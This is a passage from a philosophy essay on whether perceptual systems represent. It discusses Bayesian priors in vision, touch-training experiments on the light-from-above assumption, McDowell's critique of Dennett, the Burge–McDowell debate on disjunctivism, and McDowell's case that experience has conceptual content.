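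Rescorla is a realist about such models. He thinks that when a model explains a lot, we have reason to believe that the brain contains something like its priors, just as the success of physics gives us reason to believe in subatomic particles. On the rival as-if reading, the model correctly predicts which images lead to which experiences, but nothing inside the perceiver has to correspond to the prior. Rescorla counts Orlandi's view as an as-if reading. *Realism and instrumentalism in Bayesian cognitive science* (2023) draws a related distinction between models that describe only inputs and outputs and those that also describe the mechanism.

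Everyone in this dispute agrees that the final experience represents. They disagree about what comes before it:

| View | The assumption about light | States between the retina and the experience |
|---|---|---|
| Helmholtz, Gregory and Rock | A premise of an unconscious inference | Represent |
| Burge | A principle that describes how perceptual states form | Some represent |
| Orlandi | A wired-in bias | Do not represent |
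| Rescorla | A prior, which is a real state of the visual system | Some represent |

A realist need not think that the brain contains a list of probabilities. There are infinitely many possible speeds or lighting directions, so no brain could list a probability for every range of them. Rescorla describes two other proposals and calls both "implicit" encoding, but they fall under different headings in Dennett's classification.

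One proposal is that groups of nerve cells encode a few numbers from which all the probabilities follow, such as the centre and spread of a bell curve. Each cell responds most to a particular value, and the centre is the average of these values, weighted by how often each cell fires. If a cell that prefers 0° fires three times and one that prefers 20° fires nine times, the centre is at 15°. If later processes use this pattern, the brain represents the curve's centre explicitly, and the probability of any range of directions only implicitly, as a consequence of the encoded numbers. The other proposal is that the cells' activity varies at random, and that how often it takes each value reflects that value's probability. A single burst of activity can then stand for one possible direction, but the prior is a tendency of the system, which is much closer to what Dennett called tacit. So someone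 could be a realist about priors and still agree with Orlandi that no structure in the brain explicitly represents them.

The philosopher Ned Block defends the as-if reading with an experiment on pea plants. Researchers divided each plant's roots between two pots with the same average nutrient level. The level stayed constant in one pot and varied in the other. The plants grew more roots in the constant pot when the average was high and in the variable pot when it was low. A rational gambler would likewise play safe in good times and take risks when bad times made them necessary. Plants have no nervous system, so they presumably don't represent the probabilities. Block argues that evolution may have given our visual systems similarly rational behaviour without such representations.

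Rescorla agrees about the plants but points out that nobody has a detailed Bayesian model of their roots, let alone one that explains many different results with a single prior. This is a fair reply, but a model's success is better evidence that something in the brain functions as a prior than that this thing has content. Orlandi notes that Bayesian models also describe cells in the retinas of salamanders and rabbits, and argues that those cells contain no representations.

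### What touch can change

Adams, Graf and Ernst (2004), in *Re-learning the light source prior*, tested whether experience could change the light-from-above assumption. People looked with one eye at shaded discs in various orientations and judged whether each was a bump or a hollow. The experimenters used these judgements to work out where each person assumed the light to be. The participants then trained with discs they could also touch, whose felt shapes matched light coming from 30° to one side of the direction they had assumed. When they later judged the discs by sight alone, their assumed direction had shifted slightly towards the trained one. Training also changed their judgements of how light or dark the surfaces of a different object were, a task they had not practised.

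A follow-up study, *Efficient Visual Recalibration from Either Visual or Haptic Feedback* (Adams, Kerrigan and Graf, 2010), examined the learning more closely. Participants saw four discs at a time in a mirror and felt matching virtual shapes through a device attached to a finger. The experimenters estimated each person's starting assumption from 192 judgements, eight for each of 24 orientations. Training again shifted the light by 30°. It ran in blocks of 112 trials, with tests by sight alone between blocks. The first day's session took three hours, and some participants returned the next morning for another hour and a half.

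The 11 people who had only touch to correct them showed learning from the first day. Another 11, who could also see the true shapes in depth through glasses that showed each eye a slightly different picture, learned much less. Their results differed reliably from their starting point only in the last test on the second day. Adams and colleagues suspected that this group learned less because the glasses kept them from making mistakes. They therefore trained ten new people without touch and showed them the view in depth only at intervals, after a first impression that might be wrong. This training worked as well as touch. Among those who trained for two days in the original experiment, the effects were still present during the following week, though they presumably spent it mostly under overhead light.

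Rescorla uses results like these to argue for realism. If there is a prior, it is easy to explain why people's judgements change as they do, because the prior shifts to match the new surroundings. According to Rescorla's review, Orlandi says only that the visual system was wired one way and is now wired another, which does not explain why this training produced this wiring. Block replies that whatever imitates a prior might also imitate a change of prior. Rescorla grants that this is possible but wants to see a model that does it.

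The touch experiments support his argument less than they seem to. The "prior" that Adams and colleagues report is a curve that they fitted to each person's answers. Leaving aside any general preference for bumps, their model says that

chance of "bump" : chance of "hollow" = P(light from the bright side) : P(light from the opposite side)

The curve fitted the answers very well, but a biased circuit that gave the same answers would yield the same curve. And since people learned much more after making a mistake, a simple mechanism could explain the learning. Artificial neural networks adjust their connections after errors, and we can explain why their outputs improve without supposing that they store a prior.

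Rescorla has a better example in a study where people judged how far they had travelled in virtual reality. Their estimates drifted towards the experiment's average distance, even though they got no feedback after a few practice trials. Learning from rewards or corrections can't easily explain this. But a system that kept a running average and pulled each estimate towards it might, and it would need much less than a full set of probabilities.

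So the fact that an assumption can be learned does not show that anything represents it. Sea slugs learn when to withdraw, and Orlandi's biases can come from experience as easily as from evolution. The experiments do show that the light-from-above assumption is not fixed at birth. How far a change spreads is better evidence about representation, for the same reason that Evans cared about which sentences a speaker stops understanding together. If training on shape also changes judgements of lightness, both changes may have one internal cause. The visual system may then be using a single assumption to reach different conclusions, as a premise would allow.

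Here the evidence is mixed. The 2004 experiment found that learning carried over to lightness, but *Distinct processes of lighting priors for lightness and 3-D shape perception* (2021) argues that judgements of lightness and shape involve separate processes. *Modification of the convexity prior but not the light-from-above prior* reports that touch training changed the assumed light direction when people judged shapes, but not when they searched for an odd disc among others. There may therefore be several light-from-above assumptions, each specific to one task, which would fit Orlandi's view better than Rescorla's.

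Other results suggest that the visual system does more than favour one fixed lighting direction. Kerrigan and Adams (2013), in *Learning different light prior distributions for different contexts*, trained people to expect red and green light to come from directions 10° apart. Proulx (2014), in *The perception of shape from shading in a new light*, found that a real lamp near a picture affected which shapes people saw in it, even when something blocked the lamp's light from reaching the picture. He concluded that the visual system assesses where the light is in the current scene.

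If he is right, the visual system may well represent that the light is coming from the left now, since this can be false and affects how the system interprets the shading. That would not imply that it also represents the general fact that light usually comes from above. Above could just be the direction it starts from when it has no other evidence. To find out, neuroscientists would need to locate activity that tracks the assumed direction and see whether changing that activity alters judgements of both shape and lightness. They have several detailed proposals for how a brain could encode a prior, but Rescorla acknowledges that none is yet well confirmed.

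## McDowell on the content of a perceiver and the content of its parts

In *The Content of Perceptual Experience* (1994), John McDowell argues that whole animals literally learn about their surroundings, whereas their internal machinery only works as if it did. He would therefore deny that activity in the visual system literally had content, even if neuroscientists found that it tracked the assumed direction of light and that changing it altered what people saw. He accepts science that describes the machinery as if it had content, but objects to a view of what that science explains, which he found in an early paper by Dennett.

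### Dennett's press secretary

Dennett, in *Toward a Cognitive Theory of Consciousness* (1978), set out to build a conscious subject from parts that are not conscious. He first distinguished three kinds of access to information. One part of a computer program has computational access to another part's results if it can use them in its own work. The program's user has public access to whatever it prints out. A person has conscious access to what she experiences. Dennett illustrated the difference between computational and public access with the American government of the time. The Secretary of State, Henry Kissinger, had a great deal of information, but the public learned only what the press secretary, Ron Nessen, knew and passed on.

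Dennett's model of the mind also has a press secretary, a component that produces speech by drawing on a short-term memory store he called M. Perceptual processes send M their results from many stages of analysis, ranging from patches of colour to tables and chairs. If an experimenter flashes four letters on a screen for a few milliseconds, the stored image fades before the later stages finish processing it, so the viewer usually can't name the letters. But she can say that she saw a flash, or some dark shapes, because the results of the earlier stages reached M. Other information never reaches M. For example, the visual system uses signals from the inner ear, but people are not conscious of them.

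On this model, conscious content is a selection from content that parts of the brain already have. McDowell thinks Dennett was right to add that a person has access to the content but not to the structures that carry it. The brain may start from something like a pair of flat images, but the person sees the room.

Dennett then had to describe what it is like to receive such content. He started with the sudden feeling that someone is looking over one's shoulder, which comes with no sign of its source. He called this a presentiment and, in a passage that McDowell quotes, described ordinary seeing in much the same way. He wrote that it occurred to him that there were pages in front of him, and that his visual system had given him this presentiment along with many others. On this account, seeing differs from the feeling about one's shoulder only in how its presentiments connect with what comes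 before and after them, and these connections presumably make their cause obvious.

### What a presentiment leaves out

McDowell objects that someone who looks at a cat has the cat itself in view, not an unaccountable inclination to suppose that a cat is there. Adding that a real cat is the obvious explanation of her inclination doesn't help, because the cat is then only a hypothesis.

The difference also affects what she can think. When she looks at the cat and thinks "That cat is asleep", her thought is about that particular animal because she can see it. From a presentiment, she could learn only that a cat of a certain kind, in a certain place, was asleep. However detailed the description, her thought would be about whichever cat fit it.

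Blindsight is a real condition that resembles Dennett's description. Some people with damage to the visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet often guess correctly what is there when an experimenter presses them. Dennett could reply that such guesses are sparse and need prompting, whereas sight constantly supplies a great many presentiments. It is hard to believe that more guesses would bring the cat into view, but this is an intuition, and Dennett had said he meant to make some intuitions about consciousness go away.

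McDowell has another objection, which relies less on intuition and comes from the history of philosophy. David Hume thought of experience as a series of impressions, none of which is in itself an encounter with an object. On that view, a person's impressions give her no good reason for beliefs about objects. As McDowell reads him, Immanuel Kant agreed, but since people do know about objects, he concluded that experience must put them in touch with objects from the start. Dennett's presentiments differ from Hume's impressions, but they too fall short of contact with objects, and McDowell thinks they lead to the same difficulty.

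Many philosophers would say this requires too much of experience. They hold that a belief can be knowledge if it comes from a reliable process, even if the believer cannot reason from her experience to the object. On their view, Dennett's account would need only a visual system that is usually right. McDowell's appeal to Kant will therefore persuade only those who already think an experience must itself give the perceiver a good reason for her belief.

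McDowell points out that if Dennett added the missing connection to the message, the visual system would have no information to support it. The system would produce the message that there was a cat on the mat, and then a second message that a cat had caused the first. It may be good at telling scenes with cats from scenes without them, but it has no means of telling messages that cats caused from messages that something else caused. It could add the second message every time, and that message would usually be true, but McDowell compares this to an expression of blind faith.

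### What tells the frog about the bug

To find out what went wrong, McDowell turns to a famous 1959 paper by Jerome Lettvin and colleagues, "What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain". The computer scientist Michael Arbib suggested changing the title to "What the frog's eye tells the frog", and Dennett approved, because biologists are trying to explain the lives of frogs and not just what their parts do. McDowell defends the original title. When these scientists talk of "telling", they mean that one part of the animal sends signals to another, such as the part that controls movement. Their account includes no message to the frog. Anyone who wants to say that the frog learns where the bug is must explain how the frog itself is involved.

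Dennett explained the human case by the memory store and the component that produces speech, and frogs have nothing like these. If perceiving meant gaining access to content inside oneself, a frog would have to look inside itself to find out about bugs, which McDowell calls "merely ludicrous". Its eyes give it access to the pond. If Dennett replied that he was explaining consciousness and that frogs perceive in some simpler way, he would be granting that frogs learn about the world without internal access to content, and it would then be unclear why people need such access to see.

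McDowell describes two ways of finding out what a frog perceives. Scientists can ask what it would need to know about its surroundings to live as it does, which suggests that it sees bugs. They can also examine its eyes and nerves, which react to any small moving speck. He therefore concludes that the frog perceives at most a bug-like thing at a certain place. This is good enough for a frog, since most of the small moving specks around it are bugs.

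Research on the frog's parts can correct a claim about the frog, but McDowell insists that the frog and its parts remain distinct subjects. In his own metaphor, the environment tells the frog about the bug by making itself apparent to an animal with the right eyes. He thinks this metaphor rests on a literal truth, that the frog becomes informed of something. He finds no such truth behind the metaphor of the eye telling the brain, because the eye only sends the brain signals.

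### Syntactic and semantic engines

A vending machine that tests coins by size and weight will accept a worthless disc of the right size and weight. It responds to a coin's physical properties and not to its value. Dennett used the phrase "syntactic engine" for a device that works in this way on the structure of its inputs, whatever they mean. A semantic engine would respond to what they mean. Dennett held that the brain is a syntactic engine, and McDowell uses this against him:

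1. An animal's internal machinery has contact with the outside world only through parts that turn physical impacts into signals, or signals into movements.
2. What the machinery does depends only on the structure of these signals and of its own internal states.
3. These structures have no meaning for the machinery, so it is a syntactic engine and there is literally no content in it.
4. Animals do literally become informed about their surroundings.
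5. An animal's grasp of content could consist in access to content in its machinery only if there were content there.
6. So an animal's grasp of content does not consist in access to its machinery.

The content that scientists ascribe to the machinery is therefore as-if content. McDowell does not mean this as a criticism. If an animal had nothing inside it but uniform jelly, nobody could understand how it lived in its environment. The machinery makes this intelligible, but only when scientists describe it as if it interpreted signs of what was outside. Their descriptions must also fit what the machinery does. When they found out how little a frog's eye does, they had to ascribe less content to it.

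McDowell relies on the distinction between enabling and constitutive explanations. A good engine enables a racing driver to win, but winning consists in crossing the line first, and nobody could find out that she had won by inspecting the engine. Similarly, as-if content helps explain how an animal made of ordinary matter can perceive, but not what perceiving is. Dennett had suggested that people are conscious in virtue of having something like his model inside them. McDowell was willing to accept this if it meant only that the machinery causes them to be conscious. But if it meant that consciousness consists in what the machinery does, real content would consist in merely as-if content, and it would be doubtful whether anyone had real content at all.

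McDowell admits that this leaves us, in one sense, without an account of what consciousness is, but he doesn't think this should worry us. When people think about how frogs live, they find nothing mysterious in a frog being in touch with its pond. He thinks they can understand their own perception by thinking about how human beings live.

His conclusion also bears on a thought experiment in which a scientist keeps a brain in a vat and feeds it the signals it would normally get from a body. The philosopher John Searle had said that everyone is a brain in a vat, since the skull is a vat made of bone. McDowell replied that this is true of our brains, which is why we shouldn't identify ourselves with them. It makes no difference to a brain whether its container is glass or bone. If a brain in a vat had never had a body, he would see no reason to suppose that a mind was present just because the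 brain's activity matched a thinking person's, however closely. (He allowed that memory might make a difference if it had once had one.) To the objection that it would at least seem to the brain that it was thinking, he answered that one might as well suppose that things seem a certain way to a calculator.

This reply will not persuade anyone who thinks that experience depends only on what the brain is doing. On that view, the brain in the vat does everything that matters for experience, and the calculator does hardly any of that. McDowell's comparison works only if both are merely syntactic engines and a syntactic engine cannot have experiences, so it cannot be an independent argument for his view. The implications of his view for machines depend on whether a machine could ever be more like the frog than like the frog's eye.

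### Gibson and Marr

McDowell used the same distinction in a dispute about vision. James Gibson held that animals pick up information about their surroundings directly, without processing it. David Marr thought this massively underestimated how hard it is to extract such information from constantly changing light. Dennett complained that Gibson treated the visual system as "a hunk of wonder tissue". McDowell thinks both critics took Gibson to be describing how the visual system works. If he had been, his theory would have relied on magic, because only light reaches the eye.

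McDowell reads Gibson as describing what an animal does. Someone who looks at a plate from an angle sees a round plate. She does not work out its shape from the ellipse on her retina, although her visual system may have to operate as if it did. So perceiving can be direct for her while the machinery that enables it is as complicated as Marr thought. This accounts for much of the disagreement between Gibson and Marr, but McDowell concedes that Gibson sometimes seems to deny that information-processing has any role in describing how sensory systems operate. Gibson and Marr cannot both be right about that.

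### Whether structure rules out content

McDowell's main argument is weakest where it moves from the claim that the machinery responds only to structure to the claim that it has no content. Light also affects a whole frog only through the light's physical properties. A frog will snap at a pellet that moves like a bug, much as the vending machine accepts the disc. If responding only to physical structure were enough to rule out content, the frog would have none either.

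McDowell answers that the frog lives competently in an environment, and that it makes sense to say the frog learns things only against that background. But then the frog's way of life is what distinguishes it from its eye, and the premise about structure contributes much less to the argument than it seems to.

Defenders of teleosemantics, who base content on biological function, would add that the eye has a role in the frog's life. It evolved because its signals helped frogs catch bugs, so in their view a state of the frog's visual system can literally represent a bug. McDowell could reply that nothing in the visual system understands the signals. That is true, but it matters only if a representation needs a reader who understands it, as the walker understands the map. Defenders of teleosemantics think it is enough that the part of the frog that controls its movements uses the eye's signals,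 even without understanding them.

### Burge on perceptual states

Tyler Burge denies that the visual system represents its own principles, but he holds that it represents the world. In "Disjunctivism and Perceptual Psychology" (2005), where he criticised McDowell and several other philosophers, he wrote that he could see no sense in which the perceptual system is merely a syntactic engine. In a passage quoted in Lindquist's *McDowell Week Retrospective* (2010), he said that the representations a perceptual system produces are equally those of the individual. So when the walker sees the bridge, the same state belongs to her and to her visual system, and no message has to pass between them.

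Burge's main reason is the success of vision science. In the interview *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez 2014), he argues that representational content belongs in science because it helps explain things.

Vision scientists explain how people see accurately and when they fall for illusions, and both explanations rely on states that can be accurate or inaccurate. Burge does not think other sciences can supply the same explanations. A description of nerve cells alone leaves out how their activity relates to the outside world. Biological functions concern practical success, which is different from the accuracy that a perceptual state is supposed to achieve.

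Burge also holds that what a perceptual state represents depends on how the animal and its ancestors have interacted with their surroundings. If so, a state could be of a kind that nobody could identify without mentioning the world, even if every cause of its effects lay inside the head. This challenges McDowell's inference from structure to the absence of content.

Breed (2020) explains in *Perception and Inference* that Burge thinks earthworms and amoebae merely discriminate between stimuli, without representing anything. For Burge, a perceptual state has to come from processes that work out the likely causes of the stimulation, and it has to belong to the creature and not just to one of its subsystems. He therefore also has to explain what makes a state the frog's own. He answers that the state helps to explain the creature's behaviour and its perspective on the world. An eye that simply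 reacted to any small moving speck would probably not meet his standard for perception. So McDowell is more willing than Burge to attribute content to very simple animals, but less willing to attribute it to the parts of complex ones.

### The oasis and the mirage

Much of their exchange was about disjunctivism, the view that successful perceptions are of an importantly different kind from illusions and hallucinations. Goldhaber (2019), in *Does perceptual psychology rule out disjunctivism in the theory of perception?*, explains Burge's main argument with the example of a desert traveller who sees an oasis one day and a mirage another, with exactly the same pattern of light reaching her eyes. Burge says that vision science depends on the proximality principle, according to which the same stimulation produces the same kind of perceptual state if the perceiver's psychological condition stays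 the same and nothing malfunctions or interferes. The traveller is therefore in the same kind of state on both days. As Burge defines them, disjunctivists deny that the two states share any specific kind that matters for explanation, so he concludes that disjunctivism conflicts with science.

McDowell replied in 2010 that this was not his view. He also discussed Burge's paper at a seminar that year. According to Lindquist's notes, he accepted that on both days it appears to the traveller that there is an oasis, but held that on the day of the real oasis she also sees that there is one, which nobody can do unless there is one. Burge had argued that perception cannot give this kind of guarantee because it is fallible. To show that an ability can be fallible even though its successful uses leave no room for error, McDowell compared perception to the ability to sink eight-foot putts. Every golfer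 with this ability sometimes misses, but whenever she succeeds, the ball is in the hole.

McDowell also accepted that the traveller's visual system is in the same state on both days, which is why illusions are possible. But if seeing an oasis guarantees that one is there, and no state of her visual system guarantees this, then seeing an oasis is not a state of her visual system. Lindquist reports him saying, "Perceivers perceive, perceptual systems don't perceive". McDowell added that his heart circulates his blood, but he himself does not.

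The example of the heart shows that a whole does not always do what its parts do, but sometimes it does. When a woman's hand grips a rail, she grips the rail. Even if McDowell is right about seeing, the argument does not show that the state common to both days lacks content. Someone could hold that the traveller's visual system literally represents an oasis on both days, though she sees an oasis on only one of them.

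Burge answered in 2011 that McDowell had overlooked two elements of his definition and had an overly intellectual picture of perception. Above all, he objected to McDowell's claim that vision science was irrelevant to how disjunctivists classify perceptual states, which he thought showed a serious misunderstanding of that science. McDowell (2013), in *Tyler Burge on disjunctivism (II)*, replied that he and Burge used "the perceptual system" for different things. Burge's system includes states of the whole individual, while McDowell meant a smaller system within it, where computation explains how states arise. He complained that Burge had not considered whether one could isolate such a system.

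Burge had accused McDowell of attacking a straw man, saying that nobody equates an animal's perception with computations inside it. McDowell also rejected this charge, replying that Dennett had equated conscious content with access to the results of such computations. Miguens (2020) similarly traces McDowell's side of the dispute to his criticism of Dennett.

Goldhaber surveyed research on perception and concluded that it does not conflict with McDowell's disjunctivism. Psychologists do not usually classify perceptual states by whether they give the perceiver knowledge, so they can treat the oasis and the mirage as one kind while a philosopher treats them as two. Chirimuuta (2022), in *Disjunctivism and Cartesian Idealization*, also sides with McDowell. She argues that scientists draw a sharp boundary between mind and world to give themselves a well-defined object to study, and that philosophers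 need not draw the same one. These replies defend what McDowell says about perceivers, but they do not support his claim that the parts of a perceiver have only "as if" content.

### Could as-if content explain so much?

In the 1940s, the neurobiologist Roger Sperry rotated frogs' eyes by 180 degrees. When a fly was above them, the frogs struck downwards, and they never learned to correct the mistake. A natural explanation is that a state in the frog's visual system now represented the fly as being below. If that state had no content, it may seem a remarkable coincidence that we can predict where the frog will strike by treating the state as if it had content.

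McDowell can explain this without appealing to coincidence. Signals from each part of the retina lead to a particular movement, and before the operation that movement usually took the tongue to the fly. We can predict the strike from the wiring, and the history explains why the frog has that wiring. On his view, only the further suggestion that something in the frog's visual system takes the fly to be below is merely "as if", and the frog itself makes that mistake.

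But then calling the content "as if" denies very little. The state normally carries information about where flies are, has the function of guiding the tongue there, and can be wrong. Many philosophers require nothing more for representation. McDowell softened his claim in 2013. He said that calling talk of the machinery "metaphorical" had perhaps been too provocative, and that terms such as "compute" apply to it in an extended sense. In the primary sense, computing is something people learn to do and can do only with understanding. Scientists model their descriptions of the visual system on this, keeping some of the original concept and dropping the rest.

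But a term can apply literally in an extended sense. Physicists extended "wave" from water to light by no longer requiring water, and nobody thinks that light only behaves as if it had a wavelength. If scientists have similarly extended "represent", visual systems may literally represent things in the new sense, even though they understand nothing.

McDowell has a further reason for putting the perceiver first. In *McDowell on Cognitive Science and Epistemology*, Lindquist (2013) reports a Dublin lecture in which McDowell argued that the concepts of cognitive science are not even intelligible without epistemology, the theory of knowledge. On this view, scientists who say that a state has a certain content rely on a prior understanding of what perceivers can know by looking. Lindquist thinks this goes further than McDowell's earlier work, which did not claim so openly that a science depended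 on philosophy. Plausibly, nobody would have looked for content in the visual system without first knowing that people see things. But the order in which people understand two things does not show that only one of them is real. Chemists first recognised acids by their sour taste, yet acidity does not depend on anyone tasting it.

### How much the personal and sub-personal distinction can carry

McDowell presents his contrast between an animal and its machinery as a more general form of Dennett's distinction between the personal and the sub-personal. But as Drayson points out, Dennett's distinction is between kinds of explanation, and it leaves open what the explanations refer to and how they are related. It is compatible with Fodor's view that explanations of both kinds can refer to the same state, and with Burge's view that a perceptual state can belong both to an animal and to its visual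 system. McDowell needs the separate argument about syntactic engines to rule these views out.

McDowell cannot fill the gap for frogs by appealing to rationality. The Pittsburgh school links mental terms to rational explanation, and this may help him with people, since he holds that their experiences have conceptual content and give them reasons for belief. But he also says that frogs, which are not persons, literally become informed about their surroundings, so in their case he has to contrast the whole animal with its parts. Yet, as Drayson notes, other members of the school, such as Jennifer Hornsby, deny that the distinction between the personal and the sub-personal is simply one between wholes and parts.

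McDowell is left with the idea that content depends on living competently in an environment. This explains why we say that the frog, not its eye, is looking for food. But a part could still get content from its role in the animal's life. Whether the walker's heart is healthy or diseased depends on what it does for her, but health and disease are still properties of the heart. Similarly, a state of her visual system might represent the bridge because of what that state does for her.

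## McDowell's argument that experience has conceptual content

Even if the content of seeing belongs to the perceiver, as McDowell thinks, it is a further question whether she needs concepts to have it. The walker needs the concept of a bridge to judge that there is a bridge ahead, since having a concept, as Byrne (1996) uses the term in *Spin Control*, is having the ability to make such judgements. It is less obvious that she needs the concept to see that there is a bridge ahead. In *Mind and World* (1994), a book based on lectures he gave in 1991, McDowell argued that human experience draws on concepts throughout. His argument runs roughly as follows:

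1. A person's thoughts can be about the world only if they answer to it through her experience.
2. Her thoughts answer to her experience only if it gives her reasons for her beliefs. It is not enough for it to cause them.
3. Only something with conceptual content can give a reason for a belief.
4. People do have thoughts about the world.
5. So their experience has conceptual content.
6. But people can't decide how things look to them, so experience must draw on their concepts passively.

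The first premise concerns more than knowledge. In *Reason and Nature*, McDowell (2000) explains that he mainly wants to understand how any thought can be right or wrong depending on how the world is, not to prove that people know things. Even a wild guess that there is a bridge round the corner depends in this way on what is there. He borrows Quine's image of experience as a tribunal that judges our beliefs.

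*Mind and World* illustrates the second premise with a woman found somewhere she has no right to be. If a tornado dropped her there, nobody can blame her, but she still has no right to be there. If experience merely caused her to have a belief, she would likewise have an excuse for the belief but no justification. Pietroski (1996), in *Critical Notice*, makes the same contrast with Holmes and Watson, who examine the same scene, though only Holmes concludes that a snake killed the victim. The light may have affected their brains differently, but we also want to say that Holmes had reasons for his conclusion, and that Watson changed his mind when he saw them.

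In 1956 the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars introduced the phrase "space of reasons" for the relations by which one thing justifies another. He held that when we say someone knows something, we place her state among these relations. Natural scientists explain events differently, for example by finding laws that cover them. The third premise of McDowell's argument is that only things with conceptual content belong in the space of reasons. A reason supports a belief by implying it or making it probable, and McDowell thinks such relations hold only between contents that people grasp by using concepts.

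McDowell distinguishes experience from judgement on the grounds that we make up our minds when we judge, but not about how things look. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Someone who has measured the lines can refuse to believe that they are unequal, but she can't make them look equal. McDowell says that experience "actualises" her conceptual capacities although she does not exercise them. Similarly, a literate person who glances at a road sign can't help seeing words. McDowell held at this time that the content of an experience was simply the content of a judgement the person could make, a claim he revised in 2008.

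### The Given

McDowell meant his argument to avoid two positions. One relies on the Given, a supposed sensory input that justifies a belief without drawing on any concepts. Koons (2004), in *Disenchanting the World*, gives the example of someone whose belief that a tie is green rests entirely on a green sensation. Sellars objected that the sensation supports her belief only in combination with other things she knows, including something about viewing conditions, because a blue tie can look green under a shop's lamps.

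McDowell compares the Given to a dent in a wax tablet. An expert might work out from the dent's shape what caused it. The expert would then have a reason for a belief, but the reason would be a fact about the dent, not the dent itself. McDowell adds that replacing the wax with sophisticated physiology would make no difference.

Koons points out that Sellars's objection is compatible with McDowell's view. A sensation cannot be evidence by itself, but it might have conceptual content in someone who already has enough concepts and knowledge. McDowell treats experience as the final court of appeal for beliefs about the world, but he accepts that nobody could have such experience without already having a wider view of the world.

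McDowell also counts Gareth Evans's theory as a version of the Given, although Evans thought experience has content. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Evans held that this content is nonconceptual, meaning that a person can have it without having the concepts needed to state it. As Kelly notes in *What Makes Perceptual Content Non-conceptual?*, Evans then had to explain how people get from a nonconceptual experience of an object to a conceptual thought about it.

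| View | Can experience give a reason for a belief? | What content does experience have? |
|---|---|---|
| The traditional Given | Yes | None |
| Evans | Yes | Nonconceptual |
| Davidson | No | None that could justify a belief |
| McDowell | Yes | Conceptual |

### Davidson's coherentism

McDowell also wanted to avoid the position of the philosopher Donald Davidson, who rejected the first premise. Davidson agreed that sensations cannot be reasons and concluded that only a belief can justify another belief. On his version of coherentism, the world causes sensations and sensations cause beliefs, but a belief is justified by how it fits with other beliefs. McDowell described the result as "frictionless spinning in a void". Byrne observes that fairy stories can also be coherent, and nobody takes their coherence as a reason to believe them.

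Davidson answered that most of anyone's beliefs must be true. To work out what someone believes, an interpreter has to assume that most of her beliefs are true, and Davidson held that she believes whatever an ideal interpreter would say she believes. On this view, even a brain in a vat would have mostly true beliefs, which would be about the electronic impulses that reach it.

McDowell did not find Davidson's argument reassuring, and Byrne explains why with an example. Suppose someone sees a dog in a manger, while a brain in a vat has an experience that feels exactly the same but is about an electronic impulse. The person's experience then does not seem to reveal the dog, which is merely whatever the experience happens to be about. Byrne thinks this is a real difficulty, but that Davidson could avoid it in either of two ways. He could say that how an experience feels depends on what it is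 about, so the brain's experience would feel different. Or he could deny that the brain has experiences, which McDowell could hardly object to, since he sees no reason to think such a brain has a mind. Pietroski adds that if Davidson has shown that our beliefs are mostly true, it is hard to see how they could be out of touch with the world.

McDowell later replies that Davidson tells us to give up the first premise without explaining why it is so attractive. He thinks he can explain the appeal of the opposing idea, that an experience is a natural event and so can't be a reason. People accept it, he says, because they confuse nature with what the natural sciences describe. A child who learns a language acquires a "second nature", and an experience that draws on what she has learned can both be a natural event and belong in the space of reasons.

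This explains why someone might wrongly reject McDowell's view, but it does not show that the first premise is true. Defenders of teleosemantics base content on biological function, not on reasons. McDowell says that frogs become informed about their surroundings, and frogs don't have reasons for beliefs. The premise is therefore plausible at most for creatures that make up their minds, and even for them it depends heavily on intuition.

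### Reasons and reliable causes

Reliabilists reject the second premise because they think a belief that comes from a reliable process can be knowledge without such a reason. Byrne suggests calling such reliable causes "schmeasons" and asks what would be so bad about having only those. McDowell answers that they would leave us in the position of the woman in the tornado. We would be blameless, but our beliefs would just happen to us, and he thinks we are responsible for our judgments. A reliabilist can reply that we are still responsible for checking our beliefs against one another. McDowell needs the stronger claim that we are also responsible to what we see, and the reliabilist has no reason to grant it.

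Koons raises a difficulty for McDowell's own account. The causes of a judgement about a tree include the tree, the light it reflects and the sensation this light produces. If concepts cannot be rationally related to a nonconceptual sensation, it is unclear why a conceptual experience should be rationally related to nonconceptual light. McDowell seems only to have moved the boundary between the nonconceptual and the conceptual, so that it falls between the light and the sensation instead of between the sensation and the judgement.

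McDowell would say that what the person sees is a fact, for example that there is a tree in front of her, and that facts are things people can think. The light helps cause her experience but doesn't justify her belief. Koons takes McDowell's view to mean that trees and tables are themselves conceptual, which sounds like idealism, the view that reality depends on the mind. But McDowell can resist this charge, because people can think a fact without the fact depending on anyone thinking it.

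Koons has another objection that is harder to answer. He borrows from the philosopher Paul Churchland an imaginary society whose members perceive things as having high or low "caloric pressure" instead of as hot or cold. On McDowell's view, the content of their experience depends on their concepts, and they cannot tell from the experience whether these are the right concepts. McDowell says that thinkers have a standing obligation to reflect on their concepts and revise them. But a member of this society who did so would have to rely on how her theory of heat fitted with her other beliefs, and Davidson would have recommended much the same method.

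### Nonconceptual states and nonconceptual contents

Byrne mainly disputes the third premise. Suppose someone looks at a tile and judges that it is square. Her belief is true, and her experience accurate, only if the tile is square. Suppose too that she could have had this experience without the concept of a square. Byrne sees no reason why the experience and the belief should not still have the same content. If they do, the accuracy of the experience guarantees the truth of the belief. Davidson denied that sensations could be reasons, because they have no content to stand in logical relations with beliefs. That worry doesn't apply here, because the experience has content.

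"Nonconceptual" can describe a mental state that someone can be in without having the concepts needed to state its content, or it can describe a content of a different kind from the contents of beliefs. According to one common theory, a content is the set of possible situations in which it is correct. On that theory, the content that the tile is square is in itself neither conceptual nor nonconceptual. Believing it requires the concept of a square, but perhaps seeing it does not, much as writing "the tile is square" requires knowledge of English and photographing the tile does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* reports a related objection to Evans, citing Richard Kimberly Heck. The objection is that Evans's definition concerns what someone needs to be in a state, so it leaves open what kind of content the state has.

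McDowell replies that a person must be able to say, at least minimally, what her reasons are, and that whatever she can say is conceptual. Byrne grants the requirement for the sake of argument. If she is asked why she thinks the tile is square, she can answer, "Because it looks square." She uses the concept of a square in this answer, but it does not follow that her experience involved it. She must have the concept anyway, because she has judged that the tile is square, and her answer does not show that she needed it just to see the tile.

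This is a good reply to McDowell, but Byrne's own account needs more than an experience and a belief that are correct in the same situations. A square is the same shape as a regular diamond, so "the tile is square" and "the tile is a regular diamond" are correct in the same situations. Yet someone who sees the tile standing on one corner has an obvious reason to judge that it is a regular diamond, and may still wonder whether it is square. Whether her experience gives her a reason for a belief therefore depends partly on how it presents the shape. Byrne could allow for this, because he does not insist on any one theory of content.

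### Ways of seeing a shape

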